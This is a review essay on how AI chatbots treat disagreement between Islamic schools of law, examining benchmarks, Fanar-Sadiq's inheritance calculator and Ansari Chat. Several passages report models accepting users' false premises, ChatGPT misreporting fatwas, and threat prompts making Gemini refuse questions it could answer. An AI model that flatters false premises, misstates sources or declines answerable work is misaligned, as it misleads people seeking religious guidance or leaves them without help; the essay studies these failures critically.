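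Nobody seems to have built a chatbot on documents from before a given date and compared its answers with what the Church taught afterwards. The experiment would be fairly easy to set up, since the documents are dated. But the third-party language model behind the chatbot has already been trained on material about the Second Vatican Council, so later teaching might affect its answers even if the corpus stops in 1950. Nor has anyone published a comparison of the same Catholic chatbot with and without dissenting theologians in its corpus. The claim that an official-only corpus hides internal criticism from users is well supported by how these systems work, but nobody has measured the size of the effect in a deployed chatbot.

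## Choosing among schools of law: what tests on Islamic questions show

Chatbot answers are much easier to score on Sunni law than on a question like women deacons in Catholicism, where Catholics would dispute the tester's choice of right answer. The four main Sunni schools recognise one another as valid, so a ruling can contradict another school's and still be correct. Jurists have also compiled the schools' differences in reference works that a tester can consult. The Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia (*fiqh* is Islamic jurisprudence) sets out the schools' positions topic by topic, as does *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*, which Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri wrote in the twentieth century at the request of Egyptian authorities.

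Muslims perform a washing called wudu before prayer. Shafi'i jurists hold that a man who touches his wife's skin must wash again before he prays, and Hanafi jurists hold that he need not. If he cuts his finger and the blood flows, Hanafi jurists require him to wash again and Shafi'i jurists do not. A tester can find all four rulings in a book, put the questions to a language model and compare its answers.

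### Asking for one school's ruling

In 2025, Atif and colleagues published FiqhQA, to their knowledge the first test to score models school by school. They extracted rulings on worship, marriage and divorce from the Kuwaiti encyclopedia by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the rulings into questions and answers, which native Arabic speakers checked. GPT-4o then translated them into English, and people checked the translations. The test has 120 questions, each with an answer for each of four schools in both Arabic and English, for a total of 960 question-answer pairs.

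Every prompt named a school and asked for its ruling. GPT-4o then graded each reply against the reference answer as fully correct, partly correct or wrong. The table gives the percentage of fully correct replies for the three best of the six models. Fanar comes from the same Qatari institute as Fanar-Sadiq.

| Model | Maliki (English) | Hanafi (English) | Shafi'i (English) | Hanbali (English) | All schools (English) | All schools (Arabic) |
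|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 56 | 41 | 49 | 46 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34 | 50 | 36 | 42 | 41 | 26 |
| Fanar | 35 | 35 | 42 | 35 | 37 | 28 |

GPT-4o's share of fully correct answers fell from 46% in English to 28% in Arabic, even though the source is an Arabic book. Its share of wrong answers barely changed, from 17% to 19%, so most of the drop came from answers that were only partly correct in Arabic. Answers were graded "partly correct" for real legal mistakes, but also sometimes for adding relevant information that the question hadn't asked for. The 46% therefore probably understates how often a user would have got a usable answer.

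In English, GPT-4o answered about 23 more of 120 questions correctly for the Hanafi school than for the Maliki school. Atif and colleagues suspect this is because the web holds more Hanafi material. Gemini's scores show nearly the same pattern, although they describe it as even across the schools. Errors in the reference answers may also contribute to the gap. The researchers knew the Hanafi school best and corrected the problems they noticed, so errors were more likely to remain in the Maliki answers. A model that gave the correct Maliki ruling on those questions would have been marked wrong.

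The Arabic results suggest that this flaw isn't the main cause. The reference answers were the same in both languages, yet in Arabic GPT-4o scored nearly the same on Hanafi rulings (30%) as on Maliki ones (26%). On the Arabic multiple-choice questions of *IslamicMMLU*, the same model did worst on the Hanafi school (75.9%) and best on the Hanbali (83.7%). The Hanafi advantage seems limited to English-language material, possibly because Hanafi muftis of South Asian background write many of the English fatwas online.

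GPT-4o's top score also calls for caution because the model helped to write the reference answers and marked the replies. *IslamicMMLU* raises this circularity as a concern. As a check, human annotators graded a tenth of the replies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4o's grades agreed with theirs at 0.77 in English, and the humans agreed with one another at 0.82. GPT-4o was therefore a reasonable marker, though it might still have favoured phrasing like its own.

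All six models are out of date. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the other four were small models with seven to nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to what a chatbot would answer today.

### Getting a model to say "I don't know"

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. They tested only the three best models, using 12 questions per school in each language, for a total of 48 in English and 48 in Arabic. The prompt told the model to say "I don't know" at the slightest doubt, "or you will go to jail". A stricter version added that the person asking would be imprisoned and fined for the model's mistakes.

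With the milder prompt, Gemini declined 90% of the Arabic questions, answered about 9% correctly and got 1% wrong. These figures must be approximate, because the samples were so small that 1% is less than half a question. Without the warning, Gemini had been fully correct on 26% of the Arabic questions in the whole set, so the milder prompt probably made it decline many questions it could have answered correctly.

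In English, the same milder prompt had no effect on GPT-4o, which answered every question and got 45% wrong. Under the strict prompt, Fanar declined 84% of the questions in Arabic but only 4% in English, where it got 54% wrong. Since the law was the same in both languages, whether Fanar abstained evidently depended more on the language of the prompt than on how reliably it could give the right ruling. A developer who tested such a safeguard only in Arabic would have greatly overestimated how well it worked in English.

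### Which school a model picks when nobody names one

Most people who ask a chatbot about wudu don't mention a school of law. *IslamicMMLU* includes 800 preference questions designed for this situation, each with one correct option per school. A University of Edinburgh team released the test in March 2026, drew its legal questions from al-Jaziri's book and tried it on 26 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

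In one of the preference questions, a previously married woman wants to marry without a guardian, the male relative who concludes a marriage on a woman's behalf. Under the Hanafi option, the marriage is valid and the guardian may only object. The other three options declare it invalid, in slightly different terms. The model doesn't see the school labels and must reply with a single letter. The team shuffled the options so that a tendency to pick the first one would not be mistaken for a preference for one school.

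A model with no preference would pick each school about 25% of the time, or 200 times in 800. It would rarely hit exactly 200, just as 100 tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 50 heads. The chi-square test measures whether the departure is larger than luck would explain. For each school, one takes the difference between the observed count *O* and the expected count *E*, squares it, divides by *E*, and adds up the four results:

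χ² = Σ (*O* − *E*)² / *E*

Suppose there were only 40 questions and the expected count was 10 per school. A model that picks the schools 13, 9, 9 and 9 times scores (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 1.2, while one that picks them 20, 7, 7 and 6 times scores (100 + 9 + 9 + 16) / 10 = 13.4. With four options, a model with no preference would score above 7.8 only one time in twenty, so the second model looks biased.

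But if 26 models had no preference, and each had an independent one-in-twenty chance of exceeding 7.8, there would be a 74% chance that at least one would. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Here 0.05 / 26 gives about 0.0019, which raises the threshold from 7.8 to roughly 14.9. The second model in the example, at 13.4, would no longer count as biased.

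*IslamicMMLU* reports that only Claude Opus 4.5, with a chi-square of 16.06, showed a preference among the schools that meets the stricter threshold for statistical significance. Gemini 3 Flash chose almost evenly among them, with a chi-square of 0.32. GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali option 35.6% of the time, and the models built for Arabic chose the Hanafi option 32–33% of the time, but according to the paper these preferences could be due to chance.

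The published numbers are inconsistent. If GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, 35.6% is 285 Hanbali choices, 85 more than expected. That school alone adds 85² / 200, or about 36, to the test statistic, which is far above the threshold. The total could have stayed below the threshold only if GPT-5.1 had given a usable letter to fewer than about 250 questions. Perhaps the researchers put percentages into the formula instead of counts, as though each model had answered 100 questions. GPT-5.1 would then score about 6, consistent with the reported result. If that is what happened, the correct figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is near 128, and GPT-5.1 and the Arabic models also have real preferences. Gemini 3 Flash would still fall below the threshold, at about 2.6.

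The cause of the preferences is also unclear. The paper suggests that the Arabic models lean Hanafi because Hanafi law predominates in the Gulf, where developers may have collected much of the training text. This explanation is doubtful because the Hanbali school is dominant in Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and the Maliki school is the official one in the United Arab Emirates. Hanafi law is strongest in Turkey, Central Asia and South Asia, though family courts in several Arab states also inherited it from the Ottomans.

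### What an even split would mean for a user

An even split across the 800 answers, with 25% following each school, would not be ideal, because a user would still receive one answer at a time and could not tell which school it came from.

An even split could be worse than a consistent preference. Suppose the man who touched his wife and then cut his finger asks a chatbot about each event separately. If it gives him the Hanafi ruling on the touch and the Shafi'i ruling on the blood, he will conclude that he needn't wash. Neither school would accept his prayer, because Hanafis hold that the blood broke his wudu and Shafi'is hold that the touch did. Jurists call such mixing *talfiq* and disagree about when it is allowed. A chatbot that always followed the Hanafi school without saying so would have told him to wash.

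Counting how often a model follows each school also cannot show whether it always picks the easiest ruling. If each school were the most lenient on about a quarter of the questions, such a model would follow each one about 25% of the time and appear perfectly balanced. Many jurists condemn this practice, which they call the pursuit of dispensations.

The wording of the options is also a problem, because three of the four answers about the widow or divorcee without a guardian amount to "invalid". A model that chose at random would therefore call the marriage invalid three times out of four. A model strongly inclined to call it invalid would have to divide its choices among three phrasings, which could look like indifference between schools. It would be more useful to know how often each model calls the marriage valid.

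### Knowing the law books

A chatbot that offers parallel answers has to be even-handed, attribute each view to the right jurist, and include the conditions attached to it. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on this kind of detail. A specialist in Islamic law read 38 legal works from the eighth century to the present and extracted 271 questions with answers, which the team developed into 718 test items. The works come from seven schools: the four main Sunni schools, the literalist Zahiri school, and the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shia Islam.

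The best model, GPT-5, answered 67.65% of questions correctly when the prompt included some worked examples. It hallucinated in 21.25% of its replies, which in this test means the reply was either wrong or partly right with invented material. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded the replies. Two experts in Islamic law independently graded a sample of 140, and the researchers report good agreement between the experts and o3.

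GPT-5 scored 92% on questions about which school a book belongs to and 78% on explaining the rationale behind a rule. It scored only 47% each on listing the conditions a jurist sets and on identifying whether an author mentions another jurist's opinion and whose it is. These weaknesses matter most on disputed questions. A reply such as "the Malikis allow it" may sound learned but mislead a Maliki if it leaves out the condition under which they allow it.

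All nine models also tried to answer almost every item. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, on 3.66% of items by the paper's average, although it was fully correct on only about two-thirds of them. The others declined less than 2% of the time.

The test covers seven schools, but its overall score is a weak measure of how models handle disagreement between them. Only five of the 718 items ask for a comparison across schools, while 267 ask whether a particular book discusses a particular concept and 101 ask for a book's school, author or century. The published example of the five comparison questions is about a disagreement within one school, between the Hanafi authorities Abu Hanifa and his pupil Abu Yusuf. GPT-5 answered three of the five correctly when given worked examples and one without them.

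Those five comparisons also have a large effect on the ranking. The overall score is a plain average over thirteen types of task, so they count for as much as the 267 questions about concepts. One more correct comparison raises a model's total by 1.5 points. GPT-5 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by only two points, which is too little to show that either is better at Islamic law.

### False premises in a disputed matter

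Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with deliberate mistakes to test whether a model would correct the user or accept the mistake. One calls a famous Hanafi work a major Maliki one and asks what is typically Maliki about its method. Another states that a marriage needs four male witnesses and asks what happens if only three turn up.

With worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted the false premise in 4 of the 51 questions, GPT-5 in 9, and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in 44. The paper's abstract says that six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of the false premises, but its detailed results show five. Average acceptance was higher with the worked examples (41%) than without them (37%), possibly because the examples led models to copy the form of an answer.

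Users can catch a chatbot's mistake on a settled question by checking any standard book, but on a disputed question the mistaken statement is often true of another school, so checking may seem to confirm it. Suppose a Hanafi widow asks, without naming her school, "Since I need a guardian to marry again, can my uncle do it?" If the chatbot only addresses whether her uncle can serve, Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali books will appear to support its advice, and she won't learn that her own school doesn't require a guardian. But because the chatbot doesn't know she is Hanafi, it would also be wrong to tell her flatly that she doesn't need one. It should tell her that the requirement depends on the school.

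Abu Hanifa set six conditions for a *salam* sale, in which the buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. In one published exchange, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was told that he set eight and asked to list them. It listed eight, including the seller's ability to deliver. Jurists of other schools discuss that as a condition, so a layperson who looked it up could easily conclude that the list was sound.

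The evidence for legal questions is thin, though. Of the 51 false premises, 45 concern a book's school, author or period, and only six concern a legal condition. A model may correctly identify a book as Hanafi and still accept a user's wrong idea about marriage. Conversely, GPT-OSS-120B's very poor score may reflect its knowledge of medieval authors more than its willingness to correct a worried user on a point of law.

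### A lean towards permission

A chatbot can also have a default that applies across schools, such as a tendency to allow things. *Digital Authority and Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Jan, 2026) examined how ChatGPT handled fatwas on yoga, a subject on which Muslim authorities differ. In 2008 Malaysia's national fatwa council declared yoga forbidden to Muslims when it combines the movements with worship and chanting. Indonesia's council of Islamic scholars ruled a few months later that Muslims may practise it purely as exercise.

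Jan collected fourteen fatwas by scholars and institutions from public websites, so they could have been in ChatGPT's training data. In June 2025 he put a version of each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, and compared the reply with the human ruling. He checked whether the reply preserved the ruling, what sources it gave, how it reasoned and what tone it took. He judged six replies right and eight wrong.

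Jan found a pattern in ChatGPT's mistakes. It played down authoritative rulings and sometimes inferred permission from a source that strictly prohibited yoga. It relied on news articles when an official opinion was available, and it denied the existence of a fatwa on yoga that a scholar had in fact issued. Jan's explanation is that a language model produces the most likely text, and widely circulated material influences that text more than the archives of a fatwa council do. This is plausible for yoga, since popular writing about it is overwhelmingly favourable.

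Misreporting a ruling is a different kind of mistake from leaving out a competing one. If ChatGPT says a council allowed yoga when the council had forbidden it, that is a factual error. If a user asks only whether Muslims may do yoga, a permissive answer may agree with one mufti and contradict another, and its only fault is leaving out the second view. Jan's score depends on how faithfully an answer follows the particular fatwa in each pair, so it is a better measure of accurate reporting than of bias between valid positions.

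The size of the lean toward permissiveness is also uncertain. If most of the fatwas forbade yoga, even random mistakes would tend to look permissive, because a misreported prohibition can hardly come out stricter. Fourteen fatwas on one topic aren't enough to distinguish a real lean from random mistakes, and Jan limits his results to GPT-4o.

Other models may give stricter answers. In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, most replies treated music as permissible under certain conditions, but the Chinese model DeepSeek more often argued for prohibition, with greater certainty and less nuance. A user who switched to DeepSeek could therefore get a stricter answer to the same question. The paper also notes that the kind of answer DeepSeek gave about insurance may be overconfident.

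### Questions that leave the school out

The tests by Atif and colleagues and Elmahjub and colleagues generally supply the school, or a book that belongs to one, and then check whether the model can report the right position. FiqhQA's prompt includes an instruction to mention disagreement only when it occurs within the named school. A model could therefore score 100% and still give a single Hanafi answer to every user who named no school. The 800 preference questions in *IslamicMMLU* omit the school, but the model can reply only with A, B, C or D, so it cannot say that the schools differ.

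Marking schemes can hide the same gap. *SAHM* accepts any legitimate ruling, which is fair to a model that follows a minority school but also lets a reply pass when it gives one position without mentioning the others.

The test in *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, from July 2026, comes closer to an ordinary conversation. The researchers wrote fifty open questions for participants in Australia and the United Kingdom to put to chatbots of their choice. The analysis covers the 25 questions for which the researchers received complete sets of replies. Replies to "What breaks wudu?" can show whether a chatbot volunteers different opinions, because the question names no school and doesn't hint at any disagreement. The question about music can't be used for this because it explicitly requests different opinions.

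Claude and Gemini generally gave more detail about the law and the differences between schools, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek more often simplified. The Australian replies discussed disputed cases of what breaks wudu more fully than the British ones did, such as touching women, bleeding, vomiting and eating camel meat. Of the four schools, only the Hanbali school holds that eating camel meat breaks wudu.

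Chatbots therefore do sometimes mention disagreement without being asked, and this varies between products. The study can't establish how much of the variation comes from the models, because participants chose their own systems and subscription levels and could interact with them as they wished. The authors acknowledge that the Australians may have asked for more detail. Replies that mentioned disagreement were also not always useful. They commonly mixed scholarly views without naming the scholars who held them. A Shafi'i who reads that "some scholars" consider touch to break wudu learns that there is a dispute, but not that her own school takes the strict view.

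A direct test would be easy to run with the questions that Atif and colleagues have already published. The tester would remove the name of the school from each prompt, let the model answer freely and record whether it gave a single answer, parallel answers, a referral or an abstention. The published entry on the funeral prayer in absentia is labelled as a point of disagreement. With such labels, the tester could count how often a model reports a dispute where the schools agree. Without that count, a model that always listed several views would get a perfect score. Asking in both English and Arabic would show whether newer models share GPT-4o's greater accuracy on Hanafi rulings in English, and whether English-speaking users who never mention a school receive Hanafi answers as a result.

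## Showing rival rulings side by side: Fanar-Sadiq and Ansari Chat

Someone who asks a chatbot how to divide an estate will rarely name a school of law, so the system has to present any disagreement without being asked. Fanar-Sadiq, the Qatari system, does this for inheritance because its engineers wrote the disputes between the schools into the program.

Fanar-Sadiq is part of Fanar, Qatar's national AI platform. Abbas and colleagues count about 1.9 million uses of it in less than a year, through a chat website and an interface for other developers. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) explains that Fanar-Sadiq replaced an earlier version that put every Islamic question through the same process of searching and writing.

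### Nine kinds of question

A question typed into the chat website passes through two sorting steps. First, a small classifier checks whether it concerns Islam. In a test on 1,716 queries, it identified 92.4% of the Islamic ones. On the live site, the Islamic questions it missed would go to a general assistant. A language model then assigns each Islamic question to one of the nine types and gives a confidence score. If the score is below 0.5, the system compares the question with stored examples and picks the closest type.

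| Type of question | Share of test queries | How Fanar-Sadiq answers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ruling | 31.4% | Search, then a written answer |
| General knowledge of Islam | 29.1% | Search, then a written answer |
| Division of an estate | 17.4% | Fixed calculator |
| Zakat (obligatory alms) | 5.3% | Fixed calculator |
| Quran | 4.7% | Mostly exact lookup in a database |
| Supplications | 3.9% | Stored text, copied unchanged |
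| Islamic calendar | 3.6% | Fixed rules for converting dates |
| Prayer times and direction | 2.4% | Astronomical calculation |
| Greetings | 2.1% | Short written reply |

If a user asks what verse 2:255 says, the program works out the chapter and verse and copies the text from its database, so the language model doesn't have to recall the words. The module for legal rulings can use the same lookup when a ruling depends on exact wording. This prevents misquotation, but it can't settle a dispute about meaning. For example, the Quran's verse on washing before prayer mentions men who "have touched women", which Shafi'i jurists take literally and Hanafi jurists read as a euphemism for sex.

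Fixed programs can also hide disagreement. Abbas and colleagues print a zakat procedure that subtracts a user's eligible debts from their savings and returns 2.5% of the remainder as a single figure. In the standard Shafi'i position, debts do not reduce zakat. Someone with $40,000 in savings and $20,000 in eligible debts would owe $500 by the printed procedure and $1,000 by the Shafi'i rule. The prayer-time calculator takes a location, a time zone, a calculation method and a date. It does not take a school of law, even though the afternoon prayer begins later in the standard Hanafi view than in the other three schools.

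### A grandfather and a brother

The inheritance calculator has 27 input fields covering the relatives who may inherit. It first gives certain heirs the fixed shares laid down in the Quran. A widow, for example, receives an eighth of the estate if her husband left children and a quarter if he did not. It then distributes whatever remains to relatives on the father's side in a set order of priority.

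The last step makes the shares add up to the whole estate. Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband, who is due a half, and two full sisters, who are due two-thirds between them. The shares add up to 7/6, so the calculator multiplies each by 6/7. From an estate of £70,000, the husband gets £30,000 and each sister £20,000. If money is left over and no relative can claim it as the remainder, the calculator gives it to the heirs.

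Sunni jurists agree on most of this, but Abbas and colleagues name three points of disagreement: whether a surviving spouse may share in returned money, how a grandfather inherits alongside the dead person's siblings, and a combination of heirs known as the Mushtaraka. When one of these comes up, a component called the policy selector makes the program return a separate distribution for each position, such as one for the Hanafi school and one for the majority.

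The sums below are hand calculations from the schools' rules, not outputs of the program. Suppose a man leaves £120,000 and his only surviving relatives are his father's father and one full brother. The Quran's verses on inheritance do not mention grandfathers, and Muhammad's companions disagreed about how they should inherit. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, treated a grandfather like a father, in whose presence brothers inherit nothing. Zayd ibn Thabit, the companion best known for his knowledge of inheritance, let siblings share the estate with the grandfather.

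Abu Hanifa followed Abu Bakr, so under the Hanafi rule the grandfather takes all £120,000. The Maliki, Shafi'i and Hanbali schools follow Zayd. When no one else inherits, Zayd's method gives the grandfather the larger of an equal share with the brothers or a third of the estate. With one brother, an equal share is £60,000 and a third is £40,000, so each man gets £60,000. With three brothers, an equal share is £30,000, so the grandfather takes the third, £40,000, and each brother gets about £26,667.

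The *Sirajiyya*, a medieval Hanafi manual of inheritance that the British judge William Jones translated in 1792, gives both positions. It also records that Abu Hanifa's two most famous pupils, Abu Yusuf and Muhammad al-Shaybani, sided with Zayd. The distribution labelled "Hanafi" is the school's established ruling, but not all leading Hanafis agreed with it.

In the Mushtaraka, a woman dies, leaving her husband, her mother, two maternal half-brothers and a full brother. The husband is due a half, the mother a sixth and the half-brothers a third, which uses up the estate. A full brother normally takes whatever remains, so this one would get nothing. According to a traditional story, full brothers in this position protested to the caliph Umar that even if their father had been a donkey, they still had the same mother as the half-brothers. The Maliki and Shafi'i schools accept this argument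 and let the full brother share the half-brothers' third.

| Heir to £120,000 | Hanafi and Hanbali | Maliki and Shafi'i |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | £60,000 | £60,000 |
| Mother | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Each maternal half-brother | £20,000 | £13,333 |
| Full brother | nothing | £13,333 |

The schools split two against two on this question, so a program that labelled the sides of every dispute "Hanafi" and "majority" would misreport this one.

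Abbas and colleagues tested the calculator on 887 fatwas from IslamWeb, a site that Gulf Times' *Awqaf launches live fatwas service on Islamweb* links to Qatar's religious affairs ministry. An automated process extracted the heirs from each question and the expected shares from each answer, and GPT-5 judged whether the calculator's result matched. It found a match in 90.8% of the cases it judged. A second run, with a different GPT-5 setup for extraction and judging, gave 84.5%. Both runs used much the same fatwas, so the six-point gap suggests that part of the measured error comes from the testing. The results don't separate disputed cases from undisputed ones, so they can't show how often the policy selector was used or whether its distributions were right.

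### When the question goes to the wrong module

Fanar-Sadiq's written legal answers have no policy selector. Whether an answer mentions a dispute depends on the search results and the model's instructions. The calculator identifies disputes from the list of heirs, so the same dispute should come up however the user phrases the question.

The nine-way classifier was 90.1% accurate, so it sent about 70 of its 705 test queries to the wrong place. If the question about the grandfather goes to the legal module, the search may return only Hanafi pages, and the brother will read that he inherits nothing. The language model would also do the arithmetic itself. The true error rate may be higher, because the researchers dropped any query on which no two of its three labellers agreed, which kept the most ambiguous questions out of the test.

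The earlier sorting step also makes errors. If these are independent of the classifier's, only about 83% of Islamic questions on the chat website get through both steps correctly.

Even with a perfect classifier, whether users see a disagreement could depend on how they phrase their question. "Divide £120,000 between my grandfather and my brother" is a request for a calculation, but "Does a brother inherit if the grandfather is alive?" reads like a request for a ruling. A person who asks the second question could miss a disagreement that the system would have shown in response to the first.

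The engineers could extend the calculator's approach to the written answers. They would need a list of known disputes with each school's position, and a check that runs whenever a question matches an entry. FiqhQA's questions and answers would be a start. The list would cover the old disputes about worship and marriage that jurists have already catalogued, but it couldn't cover new questions about, say, insurance or gene editing. Fanar-Sadiq already stores supplications word for word so that the model can't rewrite them, and it could store the four rulings on funerals without a body the same way.

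### What the benchmark scores reward

Abbas and colleagues compared the whole system with several language models, including the Fanar model it runs on and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The language models had no search or other tools.

| Benchmark | What counts as correct | Fanar model alone | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PalmX | One option on Islamic culture | 72.5% | 85.5% | 84.4% |
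| QIAS | One division of an estate | 63.5% | 72.2% | 94.5% |
| IslamTrust | The option that fits agreed Islamic ethics | 83.2% | 94.2% | 95.6% |
| IslamicFaithQA | A match with one short reference answer | 48.2% | 65.4% | 56.6% |
| FatwaQA | A match with a reference fatwa | 44.5% | 65.1% | 67.0% |
| Average | | 62.4% | 76.5% | 79.6% |

The added modules raised the Fanar model's average by 14 points, which is good evidence that they improve factual answers. The designers built the inheritance calculator because free-form models make errors in arithmetic and law, yet Gemini, without a calculator, beat their system by 22 points on inheritance questions. They suggest that Fanar-Sadiq may work out the right shares and then pick the wrong multiple-choice option. If so, the calculator may do better in conversation than this score implies. But at least in textbook cases, accuracy alone is now a weaker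 reason for having the calculator than the fact that it shows both sides of a dispute every time.

None of the five benchmarks gives credit for showing rival rulings side by side. IslamTrust deliberately leaves out disputes by basing its questions on points of consensus. In QIAS, a model has to choose a single distribution. For IslamicFaithQA and FatwaQA, GPT-4.1 compared each reply with a reference answer and was instructed to mark the reply wrong if any factual statement in it contradicted the reference. If the reference answer is that the brother inherits nothing, a strict judge could mark a reply wrong for giving both the Hanafi rule, which matches the reference, and the majority's £60,000, which contradicts it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of marking may miss legitimate disagreement among scholars.

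Users liked 77.4% of the 6,441 replies they rated, but these ratings don't show whether the replies covered the rival rulings, because a user who has never heard of Zayd's method can't object when a reply leaves it out.

### Ansari Chat

Ahmad lists "multiple scholarly views" among the features of Ansari Chat, a free assistant that a team led by Waleed Kadous started in 2023. His survey compares features but did not test them. The Ansari Project publishes its code on GitHub, with the server code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone read, copy or change it. A scholar who suspects Ansari of favouring one school can at least read the code to see how it searches, which the makers of most commercial Islamic chatbots do not allow.

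Ansari's code includes search tools for the Quran, hadith and "mawsuah", which is Arabic for encyclopedia. MuslimMatters confirms that Ansari consults encyclopedias of Islamic law. If one of them is the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a single entry may cover all four schools. That would help more than separate fatwas, since the search would not have to find each school's position separately. The search could still return only part of an entry and omit a school.

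Ansari's documentation includes no commitment to present rival views. Its future plans include adding Islamic question-and-answer sites as sources, and such sites often exist to give one ruling. IslamQA's *What is the madhhab followed when answering questions* explains that where scholars differ, the site follows the opinion it considers closest to the Quran and Muhammad's example. Adding pages like these would give Ansari more sources with confident single answers.

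The plans also include keeping a record of who each user is and which scholars they consult. This could let Ansari give a Maliki user the Maliki ruling first. But Ahmad worries that a chatbot tailored to its user may mostly repeat views the user already favours.

*Ansari* (2026), a paper on the system's design and use, reports that Ansari came first on the public leaderboard of *IslamicMMLU*. It scored 94.2% overall and 87.2% on law, against 89.9% and 83.5% for GPT-5. Its answers on the benchmark also leaned towards the Shafi'i school. Multiple-choice results don't prove that Ansari gives Shafi'i answers in conversation, where it can describe several views, but they do suggest which answer a user would get when it gives only one. The lean could come from the encyclopedia, the instructions or the underlying model.

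*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (2025), an older comparison, gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, a mean score of 3.90 for its writing on Islamic subjects, compared with 3.79 for Ansari and 3.04 for an earlier, smaller Fanar model. The scores cover qualities such as style, accuracy and citation, so a polished reply that gave only one school's view might still have done well.

In one reported exchange, Ansari gave a single answer on a disputed matter. Amer Rizvi, a teacher, said in a comment under the MuslimMatters article that he had asked it about a hadith that makes Adam sixty cubits tall, or about ninety feet. Ansari replied, he said, that Muslims cannot reject the report and suggested that gravity may once have been different. The report is in the two most respected Sunni collections, and most Sunni scholars accept it, but its meaning is less settled. Another reader proposed that it describes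 Adam's body in paradise. The fifteenth-century commentator Ibn Hajar pointed out that the surviving houses of ancient peoples do not suggest that they were giants, and admitted that he had found no solution. Rizvi's comment is one person's account of one conversation, and he wrote it to criticise the product. Still, the question was a good opportunity to present several scholarly views, and by his account Ansari did not do so.

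### Chatbots for one tradition

WisQu avoids the choice among the Sunni schools because its makers built it for Shia Muslims. Ahmad records that it draws on the Quran, hadith and Shia law, and concentrates on legal questions. A system like this can correct a failure of Sunni tools, as the case of the woman who left a husband and two full sisters shows. The Twelver Shia, the largest Shia group, do not scale every share down. The husband keeps his full half, £35,000 of the £70,000, and the sisters divide the rest, £17,500 each. Fanar-Sadiq's calculator covers only Sunni law and would give each sister £2,500 more.

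A chatbot that serves only one tradition still has to handle disagreement. A Twelver Shia who is not a trained jurist normally follows a senior living jurist, called a *marja*, and these jurists differ. Ayatollah Khomeini ruled in 1988 that Muslims may play chess without betting if people no longer regard it as a gambling game. Ayatollah Sistani, whom many Shia in Iraq and elsewhere follow, forbids it even without a bet. A Shia chatbot that answers "yes" or "no" about chess has chosen a *marja* for the user, much as a Sunni one might choose a school. It would be better to ask first whom the user follows. Most Twelvers have already made that choice, so a list of every jurist's opinion would be of limited use.

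The Ismailis, another Shia community, recognise a living Imam who can settle questions for all of them. The website Ismaili Gnosis has announced a chatbot that it says answers only from the site's own research, and it invites users to ask questions such as why Ismailis pray three times a day. Giving a single answer is easier to defend in a community with one final authority, provided the website makes clear that its research is not the Imam's ruling.

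Ahmad thinks a chatbot made for one community may win that community's trust, but that Sunnis and Shia will learn less about each other if each group consults only its own chatbot.

### Letting users pick the easiest ruling

If a chatbot lists two valid rulings, many users will take the more convenient one. Muslim jurists have argued about this kind of choice for more than a thousand years. Sulayman al-Taymi, an eighth-century scholar in Basra, warned that anyone who took every scholar's concession would gather all evil in himself. Ibn Abd al-Barr, a Maliki in eleventh-century Spain, wrote that he knew of no disagreement on this point. Al-Shatibi, a later Maliki, gave the fullest argument. He thought God's law exists to free people from their desires, and that someone who picks rulings by taste is following desire while claiming to follow the law. He concluded that a layperson who hears two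 opinions must look for a reason to prefer one, such as the greater learning of the jurist who gave it.

Other jurists were more permissive. Ibn al-Humam, the Hanafi who argued that Muhammad could see the Negus's bier, wrote that he knew of nothing in revelation or reason to stop a person from following the most lenient opinion held by a qualified jurist. He pointed out that Muhammad liked to make things easy for his people. Awad's *How Should We Approach Differences in Jurisprudential Opinions on Acts of Worship?* quotes the Shafi'i jurist al-Zarkashi, who held that God deliberately left many rulings uncertain so that believers "would not be confined to a single school of thought".

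Al-Zarkashi's remark is a good defence of telling users that the schools differ, but it doesn't obviously justify changing schools whenever a ruling is inconvenient. The Mufti of Federal Territory's Office accepts disagreement on secondary points among scholars who are looking for the truth, and rejects disagreement that comes from desire. By that standard, the rulings in a parallel answer can all be acceptable even if a user chooses between them for a bad reason.

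Hiding the alternatives would do little to stop users who want the easiest ruling, since they can ask a second chatbot in under a minute. It would also leave people who want to follow their own school unable to tell whether they have been given its ruling. The single answer shown may also be the easiest one. Al-Shatibi's objection applies more strongly to a chatbot that learns what a user likes and then supplies it without mentioning that there is a choice.

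The objection does affect how a chatbot should present the rulings. A list without guidance encourages people to choose the most convenient ruling. A chatbot could instead ask which school the user follows, give that school's ruling first with its conditions, and then say that other schools differ. It should also warn against combining rulings within one act of worship. The man who touched his wife and then cut his finger needs that warning, but he will get it only if the chatbot takes his first question into account when answering his second.

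No inheritance ruling is easy for everyone, because the distribution that suits the brother costs the grandfather £60,000. Showing both distributions could give each man a ruling to cite against the other. A family that already follows one school can use its rule, and for other families the law of the country may decide. Egypt's courts traditionally applied Hanafi law, but a 1943 statute lets siblings inherit alongside a grandfather. An Egyptian brother who read only the Hanafi distribution might give up money that a court would award him.

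## Using approved answers and human muftis: official fatwa services

Fanar-Sadiq's inheritance calculator shows a family two ways to divide an estate and leaves the choice to them. Official fatwa services usually make that choice beforehand. Muftis at a religious institution write or approve a set of answers, software tries to match each new question to one of them, and a human handles some or all of those it can't match.

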